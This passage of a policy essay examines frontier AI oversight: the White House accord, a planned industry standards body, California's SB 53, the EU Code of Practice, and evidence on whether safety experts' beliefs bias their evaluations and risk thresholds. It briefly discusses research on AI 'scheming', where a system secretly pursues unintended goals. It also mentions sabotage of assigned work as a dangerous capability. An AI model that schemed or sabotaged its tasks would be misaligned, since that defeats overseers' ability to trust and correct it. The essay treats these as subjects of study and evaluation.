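1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
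2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them.

The outside auditor in this scheme checks whether a company's controls work, not whether the model is safe enough. An auditor could truthfully report that every control worked as designed at a company whose limits were far too loose. The signatories are to write the standards themselves, at regular meetings.

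The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and his administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents the agreement as the formal adoption of industry self-regulation. David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Dario Amodei called it only "a start". The text mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

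The accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, points out. In her example (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*), a developer hires a firm to evaluate its safety controls, the two agree on a narrow scope, and the firm issues a favourable report. Customers may then read the report as approval of the whole system. The firm might also have helped to design the controls. Desai's company sells this kind of assessment and would profit from stricter qualifications, but anyone can check her claim against the accord's text.

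A company that thinks METR is too severe can hire someone else, which makes it harder for one community to take over the process but also makes lenient audits more likely. If safety researchers with unusual beliefs set a standard that was impossible to meet, companies would stop paying them.

Accountants are also candidates for the work. They have checked companies' controls for decades, and the American accountancy body AICPA has announced a joint service with AIUC, which runs a certification scheme for AI agents. The service combines a standard examination of a company's security controls with technical tests repeated every quarter. Desai thinks neither kind of expert is enough alone, since people who understand a model's behaviour may know little about auditing a company, and vice versa. That seems right, and it weakens the claim that only one community is qualified. An accountant can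 check whether a company ran the tests it promised and told its board about the results, but a much smaller group of specialists would have to judge whether those tests would have caught a model that hides its abilities.

### The companies' planned Standards Authority

A few days before the accord, The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Their model is FINRA, the self-regulator of American brokerage firms. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

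The companies originally wanted federal oversight of the body but gave up on it, at least for now, after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Without that oversight, the body would differ in an important way from FINRA, which a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises. In late September the working group was still considering candidates for chief executive and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It had not decided what the body could do to a member that broke its rules.

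If the plan goes ahead, the three companies will have drafted the body's rules. They would presumably also fund it, as brokerage firms fund FINRA. Effective altruists could have some influence through Anthropic, but Anthropic would have to persuade two competitors. All three companies sell the products that the body would test, so they seem very unlikely to set an impossible standard. More plausibly, they would set one that they can meet but smaller rivals can't afford. That would be the regulatory capture that Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking, and it would result from the kind of self-policing that his own side has praised.

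The power to certify auditors could matter more than the test standards. Under the accord a company may hire any auditor it likes, but a certifying body could decide that only some firms qualify. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research would gain a great deal of authority if that body favoured specialists in catastrophic risk, but could lose most of the authority they have if it favoured large accounting firms.

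### California and Congress

California has gone further than Washington. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not retaliate against employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

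The law lets developers set their own risk thresholds. A developer must state what thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The state can punish it for breaking its own framework, but a developer that sets lenient thresholds and meets them has complied.

Effective altruist money played some part in this bill. Encode AI, which Tallinn's fund supports, was one of its official sponsors, the groups that back a bill and help its author prepare it. Anthropic endorsed the bill. But Senator Scott Wiener wrote it after Newsom had vetoed his stricter 2024 bill, and he drew on a report by academics Newsom had appointed, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, a leading computer scientist who had opposed the 2024 bill. The legislature and the governor decided what became law, and the result was milder than many safety campaigners had wanted.

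The movement probably had more influence over the idea behind the law. In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, helped develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy, in which a company names the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the safeguards it will add if a model has them. Anthropic published the first one that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own. California then made this voluntary practice a legal duty. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American state bills and international rules repeat the same few measures, including writing a safety framework, publishing it and assessing the model's risks. A small group of researchers, many of them with ties to effective altruism, thus helped design a type of document that legislators in several places now require, although each company writes its own.

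Mandatory audits could shift that balance. In 2025 California considered SB 813, a bill that would have set up voluntary panels to test and certify AI systems, with some legal protection for companies that took part. An AI safety nonprofit called Fathom backed it, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman had previously coordinated Colorado's legalisation of marijuana. In June 2026 Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had her own bill on AI auditors, jointly proposed standards for independent assessment, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). By August, lawmakers in Congress were pitching outside auditors too, according to Whitford's *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* (2026).

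If a law required every frontier developer to pass an outside audit but didn't define a pass, the auditors would have to supply the criteria, and the discretion that companies now have would move to them. Their backgrounds and beliefs would then matter a great deal. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and that there is little agreement about the key risks. Auditors would therefore have to rely on their own judgement. This makes the critics' fear much more reasonable about this kind of law than about anything now in force. A legislature could avoid the problem by writing the criteria into the law, or by limiting auditors to checking whether a company followed its own framework.

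Congress has produced drafts but few laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has put forward two of the most prominent bills. With the Democrat Lori Trahan he published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which covers catastrophic risks and would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Industry, civil society and labour groups all found reasons to oppose it, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The draft addresses two of the most contested questions in American AI policy, the safety of frontier models and whether federal law should override state law, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. In July Obernolte also introduced the amended FRONTIER Act.

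Neither House bill binds anyone unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it. The bills' sponsor does not come from the safety community, as his 2023 complaint to NIST showed, though people at Anthropic help fund his campaign. Congress would decide the final wording and could set the level of acceptable risk itself, delegate that decision to CAISSI or leave it to the companies.

Many critics on the left also worry about federal override of state law. The administration has pressed for it since December 2025, when Trump signed an order against what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". The AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* warns that Congress could pass weak rules written by the industry and block states from passing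 strict ones. That outcome is a more immediate prospect than a standard written by effective altruists, judging by the evidence from Washington in 2026, which includes an accord whose signatories write the standards and a self-regulator without federal supervision.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union has come closest to the situation the critics describe, because it asked a small group of outside experts to write safety rules for frontier models. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. It states the duties in general terms, so the European Commission had the experts write a Code of Practice to spell them out. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing and following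 the Code, and those that don't sign must show it in some other way.

The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. Nine of them, in three working groups, were responsible for what became the safety and security chapter.

| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald, Medical University of Vienna | Marta Ziosi, Oxford; Alexander Zacherl, formerly of UK AISI and DeepMind |
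| Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio, Mila, Montreal | Daniel Privitera, KIRA Center, Berlin; Nitarshan Rajkumar, Cambridge |
| Internal governance | Marietje Schaake, Stanford | Anka Reuel, Stanford; Markus Anderljung, GovAI |

At least two of the nine had clear ties to funders linked to effective altruism. Anderljung worked for GovAI, which receives money from Coefficient Giving and Tallinn, and he co-authored Koessler and colleagues' paper on risk thresholds. Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025, a month before the Code came out, with support from Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, among others. Several of the rest had worked in the same small field. Rajkumar had helped set up UK AISI, and Ziosi later led the paper on open problems in risk management. Schaake came from outside that field, as a former member of the European Parliament best known for criticising the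 political power of technology companies.

Two of nine is a minority, but a smaller share of the public, and probably of computer scientists, holds these funders' beliefs. The count rises if it includes people who share the funders' concern about catastrophic risk as well as those who received their money, because Bengio is one of the best-known scientists warning about that risk and Privitera was a lead writer of the international AI safety report that Bengio chairs. The critics' description of the experts fits this group better than it fits any other body involved in making the rules.

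The experts wrote with input from outside. The Commission began with a public consultation in the summer of 2024, and nearly a thousand people from companies, universities, civil society and governments joined the opening meeting that September. The experts published drafts in November, December and March, and took written comments and held meetings on each. They also held separate workshops for the companies that make the models. Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying in Brussels, complained that this gave big technology companies better access than anyone else. The final text appeared on July 10, 2025, more than two months late, and the Commission and the member states then endorsed it as an adequate way to comply with the Act.

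Under the final text, the company sets the acceptable level of risk. Each signatory defines "systemic risk tiers" for the dangers it identifies, based mainly on what a model can do. It must justify these tiers, explain how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and include a safety margin. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must act before going further, for example by adding safeguards or holding the model back. The Code contains no figure like the 1 in 100,000 in the sample table by Wasil and colleagues.

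A group of experts that included several people from the suspected community had the chance to propose a numerical limit for the world's largest developers, and the text they produced lets the developers choose their own. That is good evidence that such experts won't always impose their own threshold when they can. It is weaker evidence about what they would have liked, because they were drafting under a law they couldn't change, for a Commission that wanted companies to sign, and those companies commented on every draft. A different group under the same conditions might have produced much the same text.

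Their priorities are easier to see in the four dangers every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but the Code does not single out discrimination in the same way. Civil society groups objected to this during the drafting. Loss of control in particular was a specialist concern of the AI safety community long before governments took it up. But the AI Act mentions it, along with weapons and cyber-attacks, so the experts had a legal basis for these choices.

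The Code also requires independent outside evaluators in many cases. A company can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to find any. The second exception accounts for the shortage of experts and prevents a few evaluators from blocking a release by being too busy or refusing the work.

Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and attacked the copyright rules as overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. A year later, Meta signed the White House accord, which also calls for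 risk monitoring and outside evaluation. This suggests that legal consequences were a large part of its objection to the Code.

The Act gave the Commission power from August 2026 to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which UK AISI cannot do. Its AI Office reviews the companies' frameworks and could decide that a company's limits are too loose. Over time, officials may end up setting the threshold by accepting some justifications and rejecting others. Outside experts could influence them, and METR already has a contract with the AI Office. But the officials answer to the Commission, and a company can challenge their decisions in court.

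### Who has how much influence

The ratings below are estimates, based on who drafts each text and who can change or reject it.

| Body or text | EA-linked experts | Companies | Governments | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Low | Medium: they supply the models | High | No |
| Federal review framework | Low, as far as anyone outside can tell | Medium: they may decline | High | No |
| White House accord | Low, mainly through Anthropic and hired evaluators | High | Low after signing | No |
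| Standards Authority (planned) | Low to medium, through Anthropic | High | Low | Not settled |
| California's SB 53 | Medium: a sponsor and the model for the frameworks | High: they set the thresholds | High: the state wrote and enforces it | Yes |
| Bills in Congress | Low to medium, through lobbying | Medium to high, through lobbying | High | Only if enacted |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Medium to high in drafting, low in enforcement | High: they set the risk tiers | High: the Commission enforces the Act | Voluntary, but tied to binding law |

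The first two columns overlap at Anthropic, where a safety researcher who came through the effective altruism movement and helps write the company's thresholds belongs in both. If most people who write such frameworks at the large developers had that background, the movement would have more influence over SB 53 and the European Code than the table shows, because both give legal weight to those frameworks. Nobody has published a count of how many do. But their employers approve the final wording, and a threshold written at Anthropic applies only to Anthropic. A researcher there who wanted to stop all frontier AI could therefore stop at most one company, and only with its management's consent.

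## Do these experts share beliefs, and do the beliefs show in their findings?

People who work on AI safety tend to have similar backgrounds, meet in the same few places and worry about catastrophe. But most experts in the available surveys put the chance of catastrophe well below 50%, and evaluators with ties to effective altruism have published both reassuring and alarming results. It is much harder to tell whether shared beliefs determine which questions they study.

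### Who effective altruists are

Nolan and Forlini cite Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2024*, which 2,078 people answered. Among respondents, 70% were left-leaning, 4.5% right-leaning, 68.8% male and 75% white. The movement has no membership list to compare them with, and the survey team suspects that less engaged members were less likely to take part.

A government committee of ten of those respondents, picked at random, would have no right-leaning member about 63% of the time. Republicans could fairly object to that. But left-right politics is a poor guide to what people think about AI catastrophe. Steve Bannon wants the president to approve models before release, and some of the movement's harshest critics are on the left. The survey also covers the whole movement, including people who work on malaria or farm animals. Even among highly engaged members, only 12.8% named government and policy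 as their main career strategy.

### How the field judges knowledge

How experts judge evidence matters more to a safety standard than their demographics do. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), an ethnography of the field, studies how its members judge evidence. It covers four ways they form and spread ideas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

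They conclude that recruiting people and producing research reinforce each other. The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, learns about AI risk from its books and forums, and takes a job at an AI company to reduce that risk. The student keeps reading safety research on the same forums. By then, one community has influenced the student's moral beliefs, career and idea of good evidence.

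The study describes how the community works, but it does not count how many safety researchers belong to it or test whether its members judge evidence differently from outsiders. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine neighbouring communities such as AI ethics in any depth, so a reader can't tell which of these habits are unique to AI safety. Ahmed reported seeing forum posts that advised people not to mention a link to effective altruism, which would make any count of members too low.

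The paper appeared in a special issue whose contributors reviewed one another's work, as the issue's editors told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. The editors called the process "supportive" and explained that earlier reviewers had found some of the papers too negative. They may have been right about those reviewers, but the paper itself criticises like-minded people for approving one another's papers.

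In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, the computer scientists Dani Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship on 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher. The figure for AI ethics researchers was 68.2%, so the field that many of the left-wing critics come from is nearly as insular.

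Roytburg and Miller sorted papers partly by keywords, and their "safety" category includes many people with no connection to effective altruism. They also left out papers that had not gone through a conference. This is a serious gap because, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many safety researchers publish first on a preprint server or on LessWrong, the main rationalist forum. The publication is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

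David Krueger, who served on the British taskforce, once listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding academic conferences. One was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. They also have a better reason, which is that even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, and by then the models it describes may be out of date.

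The drawback is that fewer outsiders check the work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, read ten alignment papers and found no independent replication, outside audit or external test of any paper's main claim. With so few papers, the true share that had such a check could still be as high as 28%. Navaie also did all the reading himself while arguing for a new code of research practice. He found that nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations properly. Researchers in this field apparently admit doubt willingly but rarely arrange for others to try to disprove their claims.

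### How likely they think catastrophe is

The table compares the main surveys that asked for a numerical estimate. The first row shows results from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, as reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, produced the other surveys. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate short-term predictions on many subjects.

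| Who answered | When | Outcome | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly severe, permanent loss of power; no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 89 experts, mostly on global risks | 2022 | Human extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% |
| 80 superforecasters | 2022 | The same | 1% |
| 11 experts worried about AI | 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% |
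| 11 sceptics, mainly superforecasters | 2023 | The same | 0.12% |
| AI experts on a standing panel | May–June 2026 | AI directly kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

None of these groups thinks catastrophe is more likely than not, but the differences between rows are hard to interpret because hardly any two groups answered the same question. Extinction is a narrower outcome than the death of a tenth of humanity, and a question with no end date allows more time for the outcome to happen.

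The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Only about 17% of those invited replied to the 2022 round of the researchers' survey, and worried people may have been more willing to reply. The audience at the Harvard event was an extreme case of self-selection. Before anyone spoke, it put the average risk at 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean, on a slightly different version of the question. The survey Scott Alexander cites produced higher estimates, but the questions don't match, so nobody can say whether researchers have become more worried since 2023.

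The format of the answer also affects estimates, at least among the public. When the institute asked ordinary people for the risk of extinction as a percentage, their median estimate was 5%. When it asked for odds, the median was 1 in 15 million. Experts who have thought about the subject for years are probably less affected by the format, as one of the institute's staff argued, but the organisers had not tested that.

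Well-known people who warn about AI give higher and more varied figures for the chance of catastrophe than the surveys do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eight such people. Roman Yampolskiy, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Dan Hendrycks are all above 80%, Holden Karnofsky is at 50%, Paul Christiano is at 46%, and Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Dario Amodei are between 10% and 25%. These figures are second-hand and come from famous people rather than a representative sample, and the eight don't all mean the same thing by catastrophe.

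The critics' assumption that these experts think disaster is probable is therefore true of three people on the list and nearly true of Karnofsky and Christiano. Reporters have traced those two most often between funders, companies and government, so the critics' worry has some basis. But their assumption is wrong about experts in general.

The newest figures come from a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the panel started with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the experts expected harm well short of catastrophe, with the median expert giving a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%.

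Yet the experts are also more hopeful than the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026, 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. The panel covers AI experts of many kinds, and those who write safety tests may well be more pessimistic. Still, a government that looked beyond the AI safety community for qualified people would find plenty who expect serious accidents and want the technology anyway.

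Close agreement within a group wouldn't show that the group was right. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a 2026 paper, reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the 2023 survey question. Their median was 10%, and nine-tenths of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the human researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%. The models had presumably learned from much the same text, so 241 similar answers are little more evidence than a few would be. People who have read the same books and forums may agree for a similar reason.

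### The forecasting tournament and what came after

The institute's 2022 tournament tested whether people who disagreed about such risks could persuade each other. From June to October, the experts and superforecasters made predictions, explained them and read the other side's reasons, and they could earn bonuses for being persuasive. Few changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the two groups disagreed most about AI.

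Effective altruism may account for part of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. This suggests that some of them expect danger in general, which knowledge of AI would not explain. But someone who thinks AI will make pandemics and wars more likely would also give high estimates for all three.

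The superforecasters changed their views as little as the experts did, so the result doesn't show that the experts were unusually dogmatic. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten the argument. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been the most committed.

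In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people in a closer exchange. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the worried group still ended at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. Even some of the sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), so part of that gap was about timing.

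The institute has since scored the 38 tournament questions (out of 172) whose answers are now known. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On four AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance.

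The group with more effective altruists in it was less wrong about how fast AI would improve. This is limited evidence in its favour, since someone can predict the speed of progress well and still misjudge the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no clear relation between forecasters' accuracy on the scored questions and their beliefs about long-term risk. The tournament results therefore don't yet show whose estimates of catastrophic risk are more trustworthy.

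Events seem to have changed superforecasters' views after arguments had failed to. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters on the newer panel raised their estimate of AI's importance by 0.39 points on a ten-level scale, about twice as much as the experts did. Their median date for AI that can do nearly all desk work is now 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. But these questions concern AI's progress and its smaller harms. The institute's summary of the 2026 results gives only the experts' figures for a global catastrophe, so the old gap between the two groups may remain.

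Even the 2026 forecasts look cautious. In April and May, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours. On May 8, METR measured a model at 3.1 hours.

### The evaluators' record

If evaluators bent their results to fit a fear of AI, those results should nearly all be alarming, and they are not. The best counterexample is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on software they knew well. The programmers expected AI tools to cut their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with the tools than without them.

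That finding counted against the view that AI was about to take over its own development, which METR considers one of the main routes to disaster, but METR published it anyway. The finding is now out of date. In early 2026 METR reported that a follow-up pointed towards a speed-up, but METR did not trust the estimate, partly because some programmers no longer wanted to do any tasks without AI. An evaluator eager to raise alarm could have presented the new estimate with more confidence.

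In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model because of the model's hacking ability, and some people suspected hype. Epoch AI, which gets nearly all of its itemised donations from Coefficient Giving, reviewed the public evidence and reported in June that there was a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It also found that the practical gain in discovering flaws was unclear. A group that wanted to frighten people or to debunk the company would have played down one of these findings.

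Government researchers have criticised alarming work more directly. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) examined studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its makers did not intend. They compared the field to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when researchers relied on anecdotes and read human traits into animals. All twelve researchers on the paper worked at UK AISI, which hired partly from research centres that EA-linked donors support.

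Summerfield and colleagues also shared a concern with critics of effective altruism. They warned of "researcher bias and 'groupthink'" because a small, overlapping set of authors, all convinced that superhuman AI might be near, had written most of the papers. They wanted better experiments and did not claim that scheming was impossible, so later evidence of scheming from a sound experiment would not refute them.

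METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic is evidence on the other side. METR concluded that the company's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Staff at METR and Anthropic share friends, former colleagues and a professional world, and an evaluator inclined to protect the company could have let the report pass.

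Anthropic partly confirmed the concern within days. It announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but said it was relying on its expectations of future models rather than on what it had observed. Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers have to trust METR on an important number, which is what critics of the community dislike.

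These cases count against the simplest form of the charge, that people with such beliefs report whatever suits them, and against Williams's worry that these people will go easy on the companies. But there are only a handful of cases, and anyone can compile a list of others that suggest the opposite.

### How belief can work without a false result

A longer list would not settle the matter either, because it would leave out the studies that nobody chose to run. METR measured whether AI speeds up programmers because it worries about AI speeding up AI research, though the result was reassuring. A body more concerned with employment might have studied whether the same 16 programmers lost skills, or whether their employers cut junior jobs.

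How the field defines its purpose has a similar effect. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from the simple view that any research meant to reduce harm from AI is AI safety. They argue that people in the field often talk as if it meant only preventing catastrophe from future systems. On that narrower view, a study of biased hiring software belongs to another field, so its author may never apply to a safety fund, and a committee of safety experts may never hear of the result.

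Fashions in funding also steer research, though not always towards alarm. Many young safety researchers have gone into mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Hendrycks, who is among the most worried people in the field, called this emphasis "misguided" and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and the grant-makers around them, according to Transformer. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of that work. The episode is reasonable evidence that a few influential people can set an agenda, but also that members of the community will attack that agenda in public and that an organisation can change course.

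Selective publication could mislead readers even if every paper were honest. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model, and each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. The chance of at least one alarm is 64%. If the evaluator publishes only the alarming tests, readers will get the wrong idea of the model even though each report is accurate. No one has shown that METR or UK AISI does this, but outsiders couldn't detect it without a record of every test each organization ran.

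Company researchers face pressure in the opposite direction. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering. If safety nonprofits publish bad news too readily and companies suppress it too readily, a reader who trusts only the nonprofits will overestimate the problems, while one who trusts only the companies will underestimate them. Reading both helps somewhat, but the reader still can't tell how biased each source is.

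### What a fair test would look like

A direct test of whether beliefs affect findings would have people with opposed beliefs judge the same models without knowing which answer suits them. The 22 people in the 2023 exchange could have formed two teams, one for each side. Each team would first register which tests it would run, what result it would count as dangerous and what score it expected. An outside organiser would then give both teams the same models with the developers' names removed.

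The organiser should already know whether some of the models are dangerous. To arrange this, the organiser could train a dangerous ability into a few of them, hide it, and leave others harmless. Both teams would run both sets of tests, and separate graders would score the transcripts without knowing which team's test produced them. This would show how often each team judges a harmless model dangerous and how often it passes a dangerous one.

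The results would also show where any bias enters. If the worried team saw danger in transcripts where the sceptics saw none, belief would be affecting their judgement. If the teams scored everything alike but had chosen different tests, belief would be affecting their choice of tests, and a standards committee would need both kinds of people when deciding what to test for. If the worried team found hidden abilities that the sceptics missed, its suspicion would have proved useful.

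Such a test would be expensive and imperfect. Experienced evaluators can often recognise a company's model from its style, and developers would have to agree to lend unreleased models. The test would also need many models to be convincing, because a team that examined 20 harmless models and judged none of them dangerous could still have a false-alarm rate as high as about 14%.

The teams should include more than the usual opponents. A worried safety researcher and a sceptical superforecaster might agree about biological weapons while neither thinks to test how a model treats job applicants or advises patients. The organiser would need to invite people from AI ethics, and from hospitals and other places that use the models, and let them register their own tests.

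## Would these experts set a bar that no developer could pass?

Most of the criteria that safety researchers have helped write let a developer pass by making a reasoned argument, and METR has agreed in several reviews that Anthropic's models posed a low risk. Some academic proposals would be much harder to meet, and at least one would halt frontier development for now because nobody can supply the evidence it requires. How strict a standard is depends partly on how dangerous its drafters think AI is, but it can depend even more on how much danger they are willing to accept.

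### Belief and threshold in numbers

Suppose two experts assess the same model. Before seeing any test results, the worried expert puts the chance that it will cause a catastrophe at 10%, and the calm expert puts it at 1%. The standard allows a chance of at most 1 in 10,000. How strong would the evidence of safety have to be to satisfy each expert?

The calculation is easiest in odds. A 10% chance of catastrophe means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of safety, a 1% chance means 99 to 1, and a chance of 1 in 10,000 means 9,999 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the starting odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the test results are if the model is safe than if it is dangerous. To reach 9,999 to 1, the worried expert needs a ratio of 9,999 ÷ 9, or 1,111, and the calm expert needs 9,999 ÷ 99, or 101. If the threshold is 1 in a million, the experts must reach odds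 of 999,999 to 1.

| Starting estimate of catastrophe | Starting odds of safety | Evidence needed for 1 in 10,000 | Evidence needed for 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (worried expert) | 9 to 1 | 1,111 to 1 | 111,111 to 1 |
| 1% (calm expert) | 99 to 1 | 101 to 1 | 10,101 to 1 |

Replacing the worried expert with the calm one cuts the evidence needed by a factor of 11, but tightening the threshold raises it by a factor of 100. A calm expert using the strict threshold would therefore demand nine times as much evidence as a worried expert using the looser one.

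To convert the same figures into numbers of tests, suppose harmless models always pass a certain kind of test and dangerous models pass it one time in ten. Each independent pass then multiplies the odds that a model is harmless by ten. With the looser threshold, the worried expert would want about three passes and the calm expert about two. With the strict threshold, the worried expert would want about five and the calm expert about four.

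Beliefs can differ by more than this. The two camps in the 2023 forecasting exchange ended at 20% and 0.12%, a gap that changes the evidence needed by a factor of about 208, more than the hundredfold change in threshold. But thresholds also vary widely, and both thresholds in the example come from a single regulator. Koessler and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

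No test result can show which risk threshold is right. One simple rule would allow a release if the chance of catastrophe multiplied by the loss it would cause is smaller than the model's benefit. The threshold, or highest acceptable chance of catastrophe, is then the benefit divided by the loss. Someone who counts future generations, and so thinks the loss is 100 times as large, would set the threshold 100 times lower, even if they agreed with everyone else about how the model behaves. Longtermists count future generations, so critics of effective altruism may have more reason to worry about the movement's values than about its forecasts.

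However, choosing a threshold takes no special knowledge of AI, so a legislature can do it. Koessler and colleagues, whose think tank has EA-linked donors, call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds".

### Anthropic's policy and its reviewers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a good place to look for the community's influence, since METR helped devise this type of policy and many people with ties to effective altruism have worked at Anthropic. The version in force since July 8 lists four kinds of dangerous capability and recommends what any developer should show for each. If a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer should make "a strong argument" that its users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. If a model could sabotage the work it is given,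 the developer should argue that the model will not do so in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

Neither test sets a numerical threshold. The virus trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to be conclusive, so two honest reviewers could disagree about whether its results support a strong argument. Anthropic concedes that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

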